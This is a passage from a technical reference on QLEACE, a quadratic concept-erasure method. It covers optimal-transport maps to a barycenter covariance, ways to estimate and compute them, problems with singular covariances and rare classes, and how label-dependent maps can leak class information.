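$$\bar\Sigma \approx \begin{pmatrix}3.171&0.789\\0.789&1.593\end{pmatrix}$$

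The condition on the inverse maps confirms that this is the barycenter:

$$\tfrac12 T_1^{-1}+\tfrac12 T_2^{-1} \approx \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1.157&-0.157\\-0.157&0.843\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0.843&0.157\\0.157&1.157\end{pmatrix} = I$$

The total variance falls from 5 to 4.764, so the expected squared edit is about 0.236. Computing tr((T_1 − I)Σ_1(T_1 − I)) directly for class 1 gives the same number. This is a quarter of the squared distance between the classes, 0.945, because each class moves half the distance between them.

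The two maps send the point (2, 0) to different places, about (1.77, 0.33) for class 1 and (2.44, −0.33) for class 2, so applying QLEACE requires knowing the label.

### Other ways to match the covariances

Someone might instead use the arithmetic mean of the two covariances as the target:

$$\tfrac12(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2) = \begin{pmatrix}3.25&0.75\\0.75&1.75\end{pmatrix}$$

Since the means are equal, this is the covariance of all the data, so the edit would leave the overall covariance unchanged. With the best maps for this target, the expected squared edit is about 0.242, or 2.4% more than with QLEACE. The larger edit may be worthwhile if later steps depend on the overall covariance.

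Another common approach is to whiten each class and then *recolour* it, which means multiplying the whitened data by Σ̄^{1/2} to give it the target covariance. For class 1 the combined matrix is

$$\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{-1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.881&0.263\\0.132&1.234\end{pmatrix}$$

This produces exactly the right covariance, but the matrix isn't symmetric, so it can't be the optimal map. Its expected squared edit is about 0.251, compared with 0.236 for T_1.

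The extra cost comes from a rotation. Whitened data keeps its identity covariance however it is rotated, so every matrix Σ̄^{1/2}RΣ_i^{-1/2}, where R is a rotation or reflection, matches the target covariance. Its cost is

$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_i + \operatorname{tr}\bar\Sigma - 2\operatorname{tr}\big(\bar\Sigma^{1/2}R\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\big)$$

Whitening and recolouring use R = I, while the optimal map for class 1 rotates the whitened data by about 3.2 degrees before recolouring it. Other choices of R can have a far higher transport cost. For example, R = −I flips every point to the opposite side of the mean, which still matches the covariance but raises the cost to about 19.3.

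Whitening software often rotates the data so that its principal axes line up with the coordinate axes, then rescales it. If the recolouring step doesn't undo that rotation, the edit can become much larger. In the example, this makes no difference to class 1, whose axes are already lined up. For class 2, with (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 as the first and second axes, the transport cost is about 2.66, more than eleven times the optimum.

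Another option is to leave one class unchanged and move the other onto it. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, do this to steer language models, for example by moving representations of toxic text onto those of non-toxic text. Their map uses the formula for A_i, with the other class's covariance as the target. They choose steering because erasing toxicity could leave a model unable to distinguish toxic text from other text, and the model might then produce more toxic text.

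| Edit | Class 1 | Class 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLEACE | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Best maps to the arithmetic mean of the covariances | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Whitening and recolouring | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| Principal-axis whitening, then recolouring | 0.251 | 2.664 | 1.458 |
| Moving class 1 onto class 2 | 0.945 | 0 | 0.472 |

Moving one class the whole way gives twice the mean squared distance moved, over all the data, as moving both classes half way.

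### Classes that share a shape

For Gaussian classes, the QLEACE maps make the distributions identical. They may not do so when the classes are stretched and shifted copies of one non-Gaussian distribution. However, Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues stated that the barycenter of such classes always belongs to the same family, and Yang and Tabak relied on this claim when they extended their method beyond Gaussians.

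Aldrigo (2026), in *On the closure under barycenters of location-scatter families with a normalized generator*, found a counterexample. It starts from a distribution on three points in the plane with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, mean zero and identity covariance. The matrices

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&10\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\-3&10\end{pmatrix}$$

stretch it into two classes. The cheapest way to move one class onto the other splits the heaviest point, so the equal-weight barycenter has four points, and no affine map can turn three points into four. Replacing the points with small discs extends the counterexample to distributions with a density.

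Theorem 2.6 still holds for these classes, because it only guarantees equal means and covariances. But the QLEACE maps don't make the distributions equal. They send an original point (u, v) to about (0.101u − 0.030v, 2.969u + 10.009v) in one class and (0.101u + 0.030v, −2.969u + 10.009v) in the other. The three mapped points of one class all differ from the three of the other, so a sufficiently flexible probe can still identify the class of every point.

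The remaining difference between the classes is again a rotation. Before the final stretch to the target covariance, they are copies of the three-point distribution, turned about 33 degrees relative to each other. If the original distribution looks the same from every direction, rotating it has no effect. Aldrigo proves that in this case the barycenter does belong to the family, and the QLEACE maps then make the classes identical. Stretched copies of such a distribution are called elliptical distributions, and they include Gaussians as well as distributions with much heavier tails. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) notes that Gelbrich's bound is exact between any two members of the same elliptical family.

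## Estimating and computing the maps from data

Computing each class's map requires estimating that class's covariance from labelled examples and inverting it, and the inversion causes most of the practical problems.

### The procedure

1. Split the labelled data into a fitting set, a tuning set and a test set. Keep related points together, such as several X-rays of one patient.
2. From the fitting set, compute each class's share λ_i of the data, its mean m_i and its covariance Σ_i.
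3. Compute the target mean m̄ and solve the barycenter equation for the target covariance Σ̄.
4. Compute the matrix A_i for each class and form the class map T_i.
5. Apply the maps to the test set and compare the means and covariances of the edited classes.

The second step needs only one pass through the data, so the points don't all have to fit in memory.

For the fourth step, Σ_i^{1/2} isn't necessary. Yun and Zemel (2025), in *Gaussian Optimal Transport Beyond Brenier's Theorem*, recommend the Cholesky factor, a lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ_i, as faster and more stable to compute. With it,

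$$A_i = L^{-\top}\big(L^\top \bar\Sigma L\big)^{1/2}L^{-1}$$

This is the same matrix as before, because it is symmetric with positive eigenvalues and satisfies A_iΣ_iA_i = Σ̄, and only one matrix has these properties.

The equation A_iΣ_iA_i = Σ̄ holds on the fitting set however poor the estimates are, so checking it there tests only the code. Checking whether the maps work on new points requires a test set, but the sample covariances of even perfectly matched classes would differ there by chance. One remedy is to use half of the test set to find the directions in which the edited classes' variances differ most, and then measure the variances along those directions in the other half.

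### Solving for the target covariance

The fixed-point algorithm of Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues starts from a guess S. It finds the best map from N(0, S) to each centred class, averages these maps with weights λ_i, and applies the average to S. At the barycenter the average map is the identity, so S stops changing. *Computing Barycentres of Measures for Generic Transport Costs* (2025) describes the same idea for general distributions as probably the baseline method in optimal transport software when the barycenter's support isn't fixed in advance. For covariances, each update is

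$$S \leftarrow S^{-1/2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i\big(S^{1/2}\Sigma_i S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)^2 S^{-1/2}$$

In pseudocode:

```
input: shares λ_i, covariances Σ_i, tolerance ε
c ← sum_i λ_i tr(Σ_i)
S ← I
V_old ← infinity
repeat:
    R ← S^(1/2)
    M ← sum_i λ_i (R Σ_i R)^(1/2)
    V ← tr(S) + c − 2 tr(M)
    if V_old − V < ε c: return S
    S ← R^(-1) M² R^(-1)
    V_old ← V
```

If S is the target, V is the part of the expected squared edit that comes from changing the covariances. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues stop when an update lowers V by less than 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying this tolerance by c, the average total variance of the classes, makes the rule independent of the data's units.

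In the earlier example with covariances diag(4, 1) and the same ellipse rotated by 45 degrees, the first two updates from the identity give

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.125&0.75\\0.75&1.625\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}3.169&0.787\\0.787&1.595\end{pmatrix}$$

and every entry of the second matrix is already within 0.002 of the exact answer. If the class covariances share principal axes, the first update from the identity is exact. The trace of S should never fall after the first update, which gives a simple test for bugs.

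Stopping early doesn't weaken the erasure, since any shared covariance will do. It only makes the edit slightly larger than necessary.

In one dimension, the update above is exact after one step, while iterating the barycenter equation directly, by setting S to M, only halves the error in log S at each step. In simulations by Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues with two random 50 × 50 covariances, the update took 31.8 iterations on average and direct iteration took 185.5. With twenty covariances of that size, the update took 13.5.

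### The shortcut for two classes

With two classes, no iteration is necessary. The target lies on the transport path between them, and in the earlier example with equal shares it was half way along. For other shares, let A again be the matrix that carries class 1 all the way to class 2. Stopping after a fraction s of the path costs class 1 a squared distance proportional to s² and class 2 one proportional to (1 − s)². The weighted sum λ_1s² + λ_2(1 − s)² is smallest at s = λ_2, so

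$$A_1 = \lambda_1 I + \lambda_2 A, \qquad A_2 = \lambda_2 I + \lambda_1 A^{-1}, \qquad \bar\Sigma = A_1\Sigma_1A_1$$

The rarer class moves further. If class 2 makes up 1% of the data, its points go 99% of the way to class 1.

### Convergence in theory and in practice

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues proved that their iteration converges from any positive definite starting matrix if at least one class covariance is invertible, but they gave no convergence rate. *Gradient descent algorithms for Bures-Wasserstein barycenters* (Chewi, Maunu and colleagues, 2020) proved the first rate. If the class covariances have eigenvalues of at most 1 and determinants of at least ζ, the squared distance to the barycenter after T updates is at most a constant times (1 − ζ²/4)^T. However, the determinant can shrink exponentially with the dimension. With 20 dimensions and eigenvalues as low as 0.5, ζ could be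 about 10⁻⁶, and it would take more than four trillion updates for the bound to fall by a factor of e.

*Averaging on the Bures-Wasserstein manifold* proves a bound that no longer depends on dimension. After T updates, the bound on the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks like exp(−3T/(64κ^{5/2})), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue across all the classes. The theorem covers a version of the algorithm that moves only a fraction 1/(2κ) of the way at each step. For κ = 1000, the bound still takes hundreds of millions of updates to shrink by a factor of e.

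Neither bound predicts running time well. In the same paper's experiments, with fifty 50 × 50 matrices and κ = 1000, the full step needed no tuning and always did at least as well as ordinary gradient descent. The dimension-free theorem does suggest that the main concern is poor conditioning of the covariances rather than their dimension.

The starting matrix should have full rank. *Bures-Wasserstein Barycenters and Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2022) notes that updates with a step smaller than 1 preserve the rank of S. If these updates start from the singular covariance of a small class, they can therefore never reach a full-rank barycenter.

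### How many points each class needs

*Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari, 2019) gives an error bound for an affine transport map estimated from two samples. With n points in each sample, the average distance between where the estimated and true maps send a point is at most of order r/√n, where r is the larger of the two covariances' effective ranks (trace divided by largest eigenvalue). The theorem assumes light-tailed data, eigenvalues between two fixed positive constants, and n ≥ d for the class being moved. Under these assumptions r is proportional to d. Since a typical point's distance from the mean is of order √d, the relative error is at most of order √(d/n). The constant in the bound is unspecified, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover QLEACE, whose target is a barycenter of estimated covariances.

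When a class's estimated map is applied to new points from that class, they will have more variance than the target in some directions and less in others. If the class is Gaussian and d is large, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the ratio of actual to target variance ranges from 1/(1 + √(d/n))² to 1/(1 − √(d/n))², whatever the class covariance and the target are.

| Fitting points per dimension | Lowest variance ratio | Highest variance ratio |
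|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.31 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The first row corresponds to CIFAR-10, one of the image datasets that Quirke and Belrose use. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image and 5,000 training images per class. Images aren't Gaussian, so the row is only a rough guide to what Quirke and Belrose's maps would do to new images.

These errors can leak the label even when two classes have the same Gaussian distribution and there is nothing to erase. Their sample covariances still differ by chance, and QLEACE corrects for a difference that doesn't exist. On new points, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the correct class is then about d²/(2n), where n is the number of fitting points per class and is much larger than d. With d = 4096 and ten points per dimension, this is about 205, so someone who has the maps could identify the class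 of nearly every new point. Errors in the means add only about d/n, or 0.1. Reducing the covariance term to 1 would take about 8.4 million points per class, roughly the number of distinct entries in a covariance matrix.

A map can send each point close to its target and still leak class information, because all the points in a class share the same error. This also means QLEACE needs far more data than an eraser that only matches means.

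Assumptions about the data's structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Flamary and colleagues estimated the map from 784-pixel images of handwritten digits to motion-blurred versions. The general estimate was poor with fewer images than pixels and reached the predicted rate of improvement at about 1,000 images. When they required the map to be a convolution, which applies the same operation everywhere in the image, ten images gave a good estimate. A similar restriction for QLEACE would split the problem into d one-dimensional problems, one per spatial frequency, in which the classes' standard deviations are averaged. It would match the covariances only to the extent that the images have the assumed structure.

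### Singular covariances

A class with n_i ≤ d fitting points has a covariance of rank at most n_i − 1, so the covariance has no inverse. The Cholesky factorization then fails, which exposes the problem. Software that substitutes a pseudoinverse gives no warning and flattens all the points of the class, including new ones, onto the (n_i − 1)-dimensional plane that the fitting points span, shifted to the common mean. Each class gets a different plane, so a probe can identify the class from the plane a point lies on.

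More data doesn't always help, because some covariances are truly singular. For example, a pixel may be black in every image of one class. Suppose class 1 has covariance diag(1, 0), class 2 has the identity, and the two are equally common. The target is diag(1, 0.25), but class 1's second coordinate has zero variance, and rescaling can't change that. Yun and Zemel prove that, for Gaussians, a linear map to the target exists exactly when the class covariance has at least the target's rank. The barycenter has full rank if any class does, so if one class has full rank, no singular class has such a map. Adding independent noise does reach the target. In the example, adding noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the second coordinate also moves points by the smallest possible mean squared distance.

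Even when the ranks allow a map, the pseudoinverse version of the usual formula can give the wrong one. For example, if class 1 lies on the horizontal axis and class 2 on the vertical axis, each with variance 1, one possible barycenter lies on the diagonal. The optimal map from class 1 to this barycenter sends (x, 0) to (x/2, x/2), but the pseudoinverse formula gives (x/2, 0). Yun and Zemel's generalised formulas give the correct second coordinate.

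The easiest case is when all the classes have zero variance in the same directions. Their covariances already agree in those directions, so it is enough to match the means there and run QLEACE on the remaining directions.

### Near-zero eigenvalues

Small eigenvalues cause a similar problem without an outright failure. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, the fitting set gives an estimate of 0.01, and the target is 0.1. The map multiplies by 10, which is right for the fitting points but gives new points a standard deviation of 1. The average edit on the fitting set therefore looks harmless. Signs of the problem are very large eigenvalues of A_i and edited test points that lie much further from the mean than edited fitting points. In single precision, rounding can also make tiny eigenvalues negative, and taking their square roots then produces invalid numbers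 throughout the result. Double precision and a small positive floor on the eigenvalues fix the rounding problem but not the sampling error.

*Shrinkage* blends the estimated covariance with a more stable matrix. On their image data, Flamary and colleagues replaced each Σ_i with (1 − α)Σ_i + αI, using α = 10⁻⁶. Such a small α makes the matrix invertible but does little about sampling error. For erasure, a better choice is probably to shrink towards the average of the class covariances:

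$$\tilde\Sigma_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,\Sigma_i + \alpha_i\sum_{j=1}^k\lambda_j\Sigma_j$$

If every α_i is 1, all the classes get the same covariance, every A_i is the identity, and the maps only shift the class means onto m̄. The label-dependent version of LEACE, described by the research group EleutherAI, does the same for class labels. Smaller values of α_i correct more of the covariance difference but also fit more of the noise. The values can be chosen using the tuning set. With shrinkage, however, the covariances no longer match exactly, even on the fitting set.

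Alternatively, the user can estimate the maps only in the r directions with the most within-class variance, averaged over all classes. Choosing the directions separately for each class would reveal the label. Setting the remaining directions to their overall mean preserves quadratic guardedness but destroys any other information they contained. Matching only their means keeps that information, but also keeps any covariance differences between the classes. In the example of two identical classes, keeping only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions lowers the average log-likelihood ratio from 205 to about 0.12. Someone with the maps would still guess the label correctly about 60% of the time.

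### Rare classes

These problems are all worst for rare classes. A 1% class in a dataset of 100,000 has only 1,000 points, so its sample covariance is singular in 4,096 dimensions. The class hardly affects the target because its share is small, but it has the noisiest map and moves furthest. Averages over the whole test set will hide the damage, so the checks in step 5 should be separate for each class.

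A rare class can have a larger α_i than the others. If that isn't enough, it can be given only a mean shift. If the fitting set oversamples rare classes, the λ_i should still be the class shares in the data to be edited, because these weights minimize the average edit.

### Memory and running time

A covariance matrix with d = 4096 has 16.8 million entries and takes 134 MB in double precision. For k = 10 classes, the covariance matrices take 1.34 GB, and the iteration needs several more matrices of the same size as workspace. The finished maps take 0.67 GB in single precision. LEACE stores only about 2d(k − 1) numbers, or 0.3 MB, which is over two thousand times less.

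Estimating the covariances takes on the order of nd² operations, where n is now the total number of points, and each update of S takes on the order of kd³. If an eigendecomposition takes about 9d³ operations and a matrix multiplication 2d³, one update with ten classes and d = 4096 takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations. Twenty updates would take roughly four minutes on hardware that sustains 10¹² operations per second. Estimating the covariances from 40,960 points per class takes about as long as one update. Editing a point afterwards requires one matrix–vector product, or 16.8 million multiplications. In a 100-dimensional subspace, the whole barycenter calculation takes a fraction of a second. For most users, collecting enough labelled points will be harder than the computation.

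### Available software

EleutherAI's *concept-erasure* (2023), the Python library for LEACE, has two main components, according to its README. `LeaceFitter` accumulates the statistics batch by batch in O(d²) memory, and `LeaceEraser` applies the finished edit in O(dk) memory. The README does not mention a quadratic eraser, so anyone who wants QLEACE would have to look for one in the source code or implement the steps above. Quirke and Belrose assume full-rank covariances, so a new implementation would also need to handle singular ones.

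The Python Optimal Transport library implements part of the computation. Its `LinearTransport` class, which Flamary and colleagues used in their experiments, estimates the affine map from one sample to another. For a two-class concept, this gives the matrix A in the shortcut.

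## Erasing with known labels, and how the label can enter the output

QLEACE has a separate map for each class, so applying it to a point requires knowing the point's class. Using the label keeps the edit small. It also makes the edited vector partly a function of the label, and a probe can sometimes recover the label from traces the maps leave in the vector.

### Each map is correct for one class

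In the earlier two-dimensional example, class 1 has covariance diag(4, 1) and class 2 is the same ellipse rotated by 45 degrees. The map T_1 carries class 1 to the target covariance. If someone applies T_1 to class 2 instead, the result is

$$T_1\Sigma_2T_1 \approx \begin{pmatrix}2.47&2.53\\2.53&4.38\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{while the target is}\qquad \bar\Sigma \approx \begin{pmatrix}3.17&0.79\\0.79&1.59\end{pmatrix}$$

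The erasure comes entirely from treating the two classes differently. Applying T_1 to every point would erase nothing, because T_1 is invertible and a probe could undo it. The best quadratic rule would still be right about 65.5% of the time.

Wrong labels therefore weaken the erasure. If the maps are correct but a random 10% of the points in each class have the wrong label and go through the wrong map, the entries of Σ_1 − Σ_2 fall in size from 1.5 to about 0.35, so 23% of the covariance difference remains.

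Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, explains why the best erasers tend to need the label. An eraser that makes the representation independent of Z and keeps as much other information as possible must be one-to-one within each class, so that someone who knew the class could recover the original vector. It therefore applies a different invertible map to each class, and all the maps lead to the same distribution. The classes usually overlap, so the vector alone doesn't determine which map to use.

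Saillenfest uses a classifier to predict the class, and tests the method on synthetic data. The method can also move a point to its counterpart in the other class, but points that the classifier got wrong moved in roughly the opposite of the correct direction.

### Why the data processing inequality gives no protection

A label-free eraser f has a safety property that holds however badly someone chooses f. If g is any probe of the erased vector, then g(f(x)) is itself a function of x, so someone could have used it as a probe of the original vector. The best possible probe of f(X) therefore can't beat the best possible probe of X. The *data processing inequality* states this in terms of information:

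$$I(f(X);Z) \le I(X;Z)$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. EleutherAI gives this inequality as the reason LEACE can't add information about the label. It also applies to the neural network in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, which needs labels in training but only X afterwards. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also limits the eraser to X, since its definition of perfect erasure requires an output f(X) that has zero mutual information with the concept.

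The output of QLEACE is T_Z(X), a function of both X and Z. For such an output the inequality says only that

$$I(T_Z(X);Z) \le I\big((X,Z);Z\big) = H(Z)$$

where H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the label, or 1 bit for two equally common classes. Every variable satisfies this bound, so it rules nothing out. An eraser that uses the label can raise the information about it from almost nothing to the maximum.

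For clear photographs, such a rise can only be small. People can name the object in most of them, so the original image already contains nearly all the information about its class. The main danger here is that the maps add a cue that a network can use more easily than the shapes and textures in the picture.

The data processing inequality doesn't prevent a function of X from making information already in X easier to extract. LEACE is partly protected against this because it is affine. A fully connected network that takes LEACE's output could be replaced by one of the same size that computes the same function from the original data, with the LEACE map folded into its first layer. This argument doesn't apply to convolutional networks, because their first layer can't represent every linear map. It also covers only what a network can compute, which may differ from what it learns quickly.

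### How the maps mark each class

Quirke and Belrose explain the added information geometrically. Pixel values have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, so images of every class lie in the same high-dimensional cube. Each class map stretches, skews and shifts this cube into a parallelepiped (a slanted box). The k maps put the edited data in k different boxes, which a sufficiently expressive network can learn to tell apart.

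For example, suppose a pixel has a mean of 0.5 in both of two equally common classes, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The target standard deviation is 0.25, so the maps multiply distances from the mean by 1.25 and 0.833. The range from 0 to 1 becomes −0.125 to 1.125 for the first class and 0.083 to 0.917 for the second. Any value outside the second range must come from the first class, and one such value among an image's thousands of pixels is enough to identify its class.

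More generally, if p_i is the density of class i before the edit, its density at a point y afterwards is

$$\frac{p_i\big(T_i^{-1}(y)\big)}{\det A_i}$$

The best probe multiplies this by the class share λ_i and picks the class with the largest product. In effect, it undoes each class's map and compares how plausible each resulting point is as a member of that class. A network can learn to approximate this comparison from labelled examples of edited data, without being given the maps.

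Features other than sharp boundaries can also survive the edit. In an example constructed for this reference, two classes are equally common and X is −2, −1, 1 or 2. Each class is symmetric about zero, so both means are zero. The classes differ only in how often |X| = 2, which is half the time in class 0 and 60% of the time in class 1. The best guess from X is class 1 if |X| = 2 and class 0 otherwise, which is right 55% of the time.

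QLEACE matches the variances by rescaling each class.

| | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Multiplier | 1.029 | 0.972 |
| Values after | ±1.029, ±2.058 | ±0.972, ±1.945 |
| Variance after | 2.648 | 2.648 |

The classes now have the same mean and variance but no values in common. The rule "class 1 if |x| is below 1 or between 1.5 and 2, otherwise class 0" classifies every point correctly. The mutual information between the data and the label has risen from about 0.007 bits to 1 bit, although the expected squared edit is only 0.002. A small edit is therefore not evidence that an eraser has added little information about the label.

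Quadratic guardedness holds here, and the guarantee extends to cubic predictors because the symmetry makes the third moments zero in both classes. However, even quadratic rules have become more accurate. The rule "class 0 if x² > 4, otherwise class 1" is right 75% of the time. A polynomial needs degree 6 to separate the classes completely, while a small neural network needs to learn only a few thresholds.

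Rounding the edited values to whole numbers would remove the new information, but it would also restore the original data with its unequal variances. Noise already in the data helps more. If every original value carried independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a probe could still identify the class about 99.9% of the time after the edit, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, this falls to about 67%. Before the edit, the best accuracy is about 55% in both cases. The leak is largest where the data has fine structure on the scale of the edit, such as hard limits or a grid of allowed values. Digital images have both because their pixels usually take whole values from 0 to 255.

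If the classes are exactly Gaussian, the output contains no information about the label, because the difference between the maps exactly cancels the difference between the original classes. In one dimension, this is true for classes of any shape if one is a shifted and stretched copy of the other. The four-value classes have different shares of their points on the outer values, so no shift or stretch could make them match.

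The cancellation also depends on accurate maps. In the earlier example of two identical Gaussian classes, everything a probe could find after the edit came from sampling error in the maps.

### The earlier case of oracle LEACE

The same problem had already appeared with means alone. In an appendix to *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues derive *oracle LEACE*, a version for people who know the label of every point:

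$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z])$$

In this formula Z is a vector with a 1 in the position of the point's class and zeros elsewhere. Σ_XZ is the covariance between X and Z, and Σ_ZZ is the covariance of Z. The formula is a linear regression run in the unusual direction, predicting the representation from the label. It keeps the part of X that the label fails to predict, then adds a constant so that the overall mean stays the same. For class labels, the best prediction is the class mean, so the formula reduces to

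$$X' = X - m_Z + \bar m$$

Each class shifts so that its mean equals the common mean, without changing shape. With two classes and δ = m_1 − m_2, class 1 moves by −λ_2δ and class 2 by λ_1δ. By the theorem, no other variable with zero covariance with Z is closer to X in mean squared distance, even if it is a nonlinear function of X and Z.

Using the label during erasure can preserve a great deal of information. Take two equally common classes on a line, N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). LEACE must remove the only dimension, so it sends every point to 0, with an expected squared change of 2. Oracle LEACE shifts the first class up by 1 and the second down by 1, so both become N(0, 1). The expected squared change is 1, and all the variation within each class survives. The output contains no information about the label because the classes are Gaussian with equal variances.

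When a pixel is either 0 or 1, oracle LEACE reveals the label in its output. Suppose the pixel is 1 in 50% of one class and 60% of the other. The class means are 0.5 and 0.6, so oracle LEACE adds 0.05 to the first class and subtracts 0.05 from the second. The possible values become 0.05 and 1.05 in the first class and −0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Both classes now have a mean of 0.55, but they share no values, so the pixel's value identifies the class with certainty.

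EleutherAI published oracle LEACE with a warning against training deep networks on its output, and recommended ordinary LEACE instead. In the group's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on data edited with oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. QLEACE later had the same effect on some image datasets and architectures. It has more ways to cause this, because its maps change the shape of each class as well as its position.

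### Frozen networks and retrained ones

EleutherAI suspects that oracle LEACE is most useful for editing the activations of a frozen, pre-trained model, which can't adapt to the traces in the edited data. Such a model learned its weights from unedited data, where a value of 1.029 rather than 0.972 had no special meaning. A network that trains on the edited data can lower its loss by learning such regularities. The same advice applies to QLEACE, but it is a judgement about what is likely, and no theorem supports it.

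A frozen model can also respond to the traces by accident. For example, one of its units might switch on when x ≥ 2. On the four-value data, that unit is on for 25% of class 0 and 30% of class 1 before the edit. After the edit, it is still on for 25% of class 0 but for none of class 1, because 1.945 is just below the threshold. The gap between the classes therefore grows from 5 percentage points to 25. This is a reason to compare a frozen model's outputs across classes after editing it.

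The protection also doesn't extend to anything trained after the edit. A researcher might edit an early layer of a frozen language model and then train a probe on a later layer. The frozen layers in between can't add information about the label, but they can pass on what the maps put there, and the probe can learn it. A high probe score therefore wouldn't show that the model had rebuilt the concept from other evidence.

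Labels cause another problem in language models when they depend on text the model hasn't read yet. For example, it may take the next word to tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb. An edit at "run" that uses this label could then leak information about the next word to the model, which is supposed to predict it. A label-free eraser can't leak this information because it computes its edit from the activation alone.

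### When the label is available, and when using it defeats the purpose

Erasure with known labels is most naturally suited to interpretability experiments, where the model is usually frozen. As EleutherAI points out, researchers often already have a concept label for each input in a fixed set. They can apply the class maps, run the rest of the model and measure how much its behaviour changes. This edit is smaller than a label-free method would need for the same guarantee.

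A reader commenting on a post by d_model, a group that trains AI agents to do interpretability research, gave an informal example using ESM-2, a language model that predicts the amino acids in a protein sequence. The reader described removing information about secondary structure, the local folding of a protein into helices and strands. They first tried an edit based on the difference in class means, then one inspired by QLEACE, which lowered the likelihood of the true amino acid by 2%. The reader concluded that the model uses the shape of the helix and strand classes as well as their averages. The comment reports no control edit of similar size, so general damage to the activations could explain some of the drop.

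One-off edits to a dataset can also be reasonable when nobody is trying to hide the attribute. In the gene expression example, scientists know which laboratory processed each sample, so they can use class maps to merge the batches. A flexible model trained on the merged data might still learn to recognise the laboratories, so simple analyses are safer than neural networks.

Quirke and Belrose edit labelled image datasets for a different reason, to find out whether networks can still learn the classes once the classes' means and covariances match. They have every label they need, but they train networks on the edited images, which the earlier warning advises against. If a network succeeds on QLEACE data, that result alone can't show whether it learned from higher-order patterns in the original images or from traces of the maps.

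The label is often missing in deployment. A company that wants its classifier to ignore gender in biographies would need to know each new person's gender to choose a map. Even then, two people with identical vectors would receive different edited vectors if their recorded genders differed, so the classifier could still treat them differently because of gender. People usually use a label-free eraser or a predicted label instead, but each gives up part of what QLEACE guarantees.

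Label-dependent erasure is worst suited to hiding the attribute from an adversary, even when every label is known. The hospital in the earlier example knows which patients had a chest tube, so it could apply a separate map to each group before sharing the vectors. But an attacker who knows the status of some patients could train a network on their edited vectors to detect the traces that the two maps leave, and then use those traces to infer everyone else's status.

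## Erasing without labels, and how much each method leaves behind

A label-free eraser works on new points whose class is unknown, and because it is a function of X alone, it can't add information about the label. Such a function can match class means with little loss, since LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions for k classes. Covariances are much harder to match with one function, and most practical methods match them only partly.

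### The limit on affine erasers

Suppose an eraser sends every point x to Mx + b. Class i then has covariance MΣ_iMᵀ, so for two classes the covariances match exactly when

$$M\Delta M^\top = 0, \qquad \Delta = \Sigma_1-\Sigma_2$$

If M is invertible, this forces Δ to be zero, so the covariances already matched. When the covariances differ, an affine eraser must therefore discard dimensions to match them. Adding random noise from the same distribution to every point doesn't help, because it adds the same covariance to both classes.

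The number of dimensions that can survive has a simple limit, derived here for this reference. Let p, q and n₀ be the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues of Δ. The rows of M span a subspace R, and the condition on M says that vᵀΔw = 0 for all v and w in R. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span a p-dimensional subspace in which vᵀΔv is positive for every nonzero v. R can't contain any such v, so it has at most d − p = q + n₀ dimensions. The same argument with the negative eigenvalues gives at most p + n₀. Together,

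$$\operatorname{rank} M \le \min(p,q) + n_0$$

Pairing eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have opposite signs attains this limit. Let u have eigenvalue α > 0 and w have eigenvalue −β < 0. Along the direction √β u + √α w, the variance difference is βα − αβ = 0, so the eraser can keep one dimension from each pair and lose the other. The covariance difference has no cross terms between directions from different pairs, so the eraser can keep all of these directions together, along with every direction whose eigenvalue is zero. An exact eraser therefore has to lose at least max(p, q) dimensions, and matching the means removes at most one more.

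If Δ has full rank and equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, exact affine erasure removes half the dimensions of the representation. If one class has more variance than the other in every direction, all of Δ's eigenvalues have the same sign, and the only exact affine eraser maps every point to the same place. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) had already pointed out in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* that exact covariance matching by projection can be impossible in this case. Changing the units of the data doesn't help, because an invertible change of coordinates preserves the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues (p, q and n₀).

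More classes make the problem worse, because R must satisfy the condition for every pair. Specifying an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes r(d − r) numbers, and each of the k − 1 independent covariance differences imposes r(r + 1)/2 equations. If the covariances have no special relationship to each other, r can therefore be at most (2d − k + 1)/(k + 1). For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 3,072 numbers per image, this limit is 557 dimensions, and the true maximum may be lower.

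### Predicting the label first

One way around the limit is to train a classifier to predict each point's class and then apply the QLEACE map for the predicted class. The combined map depends only on X, but it is not affine.

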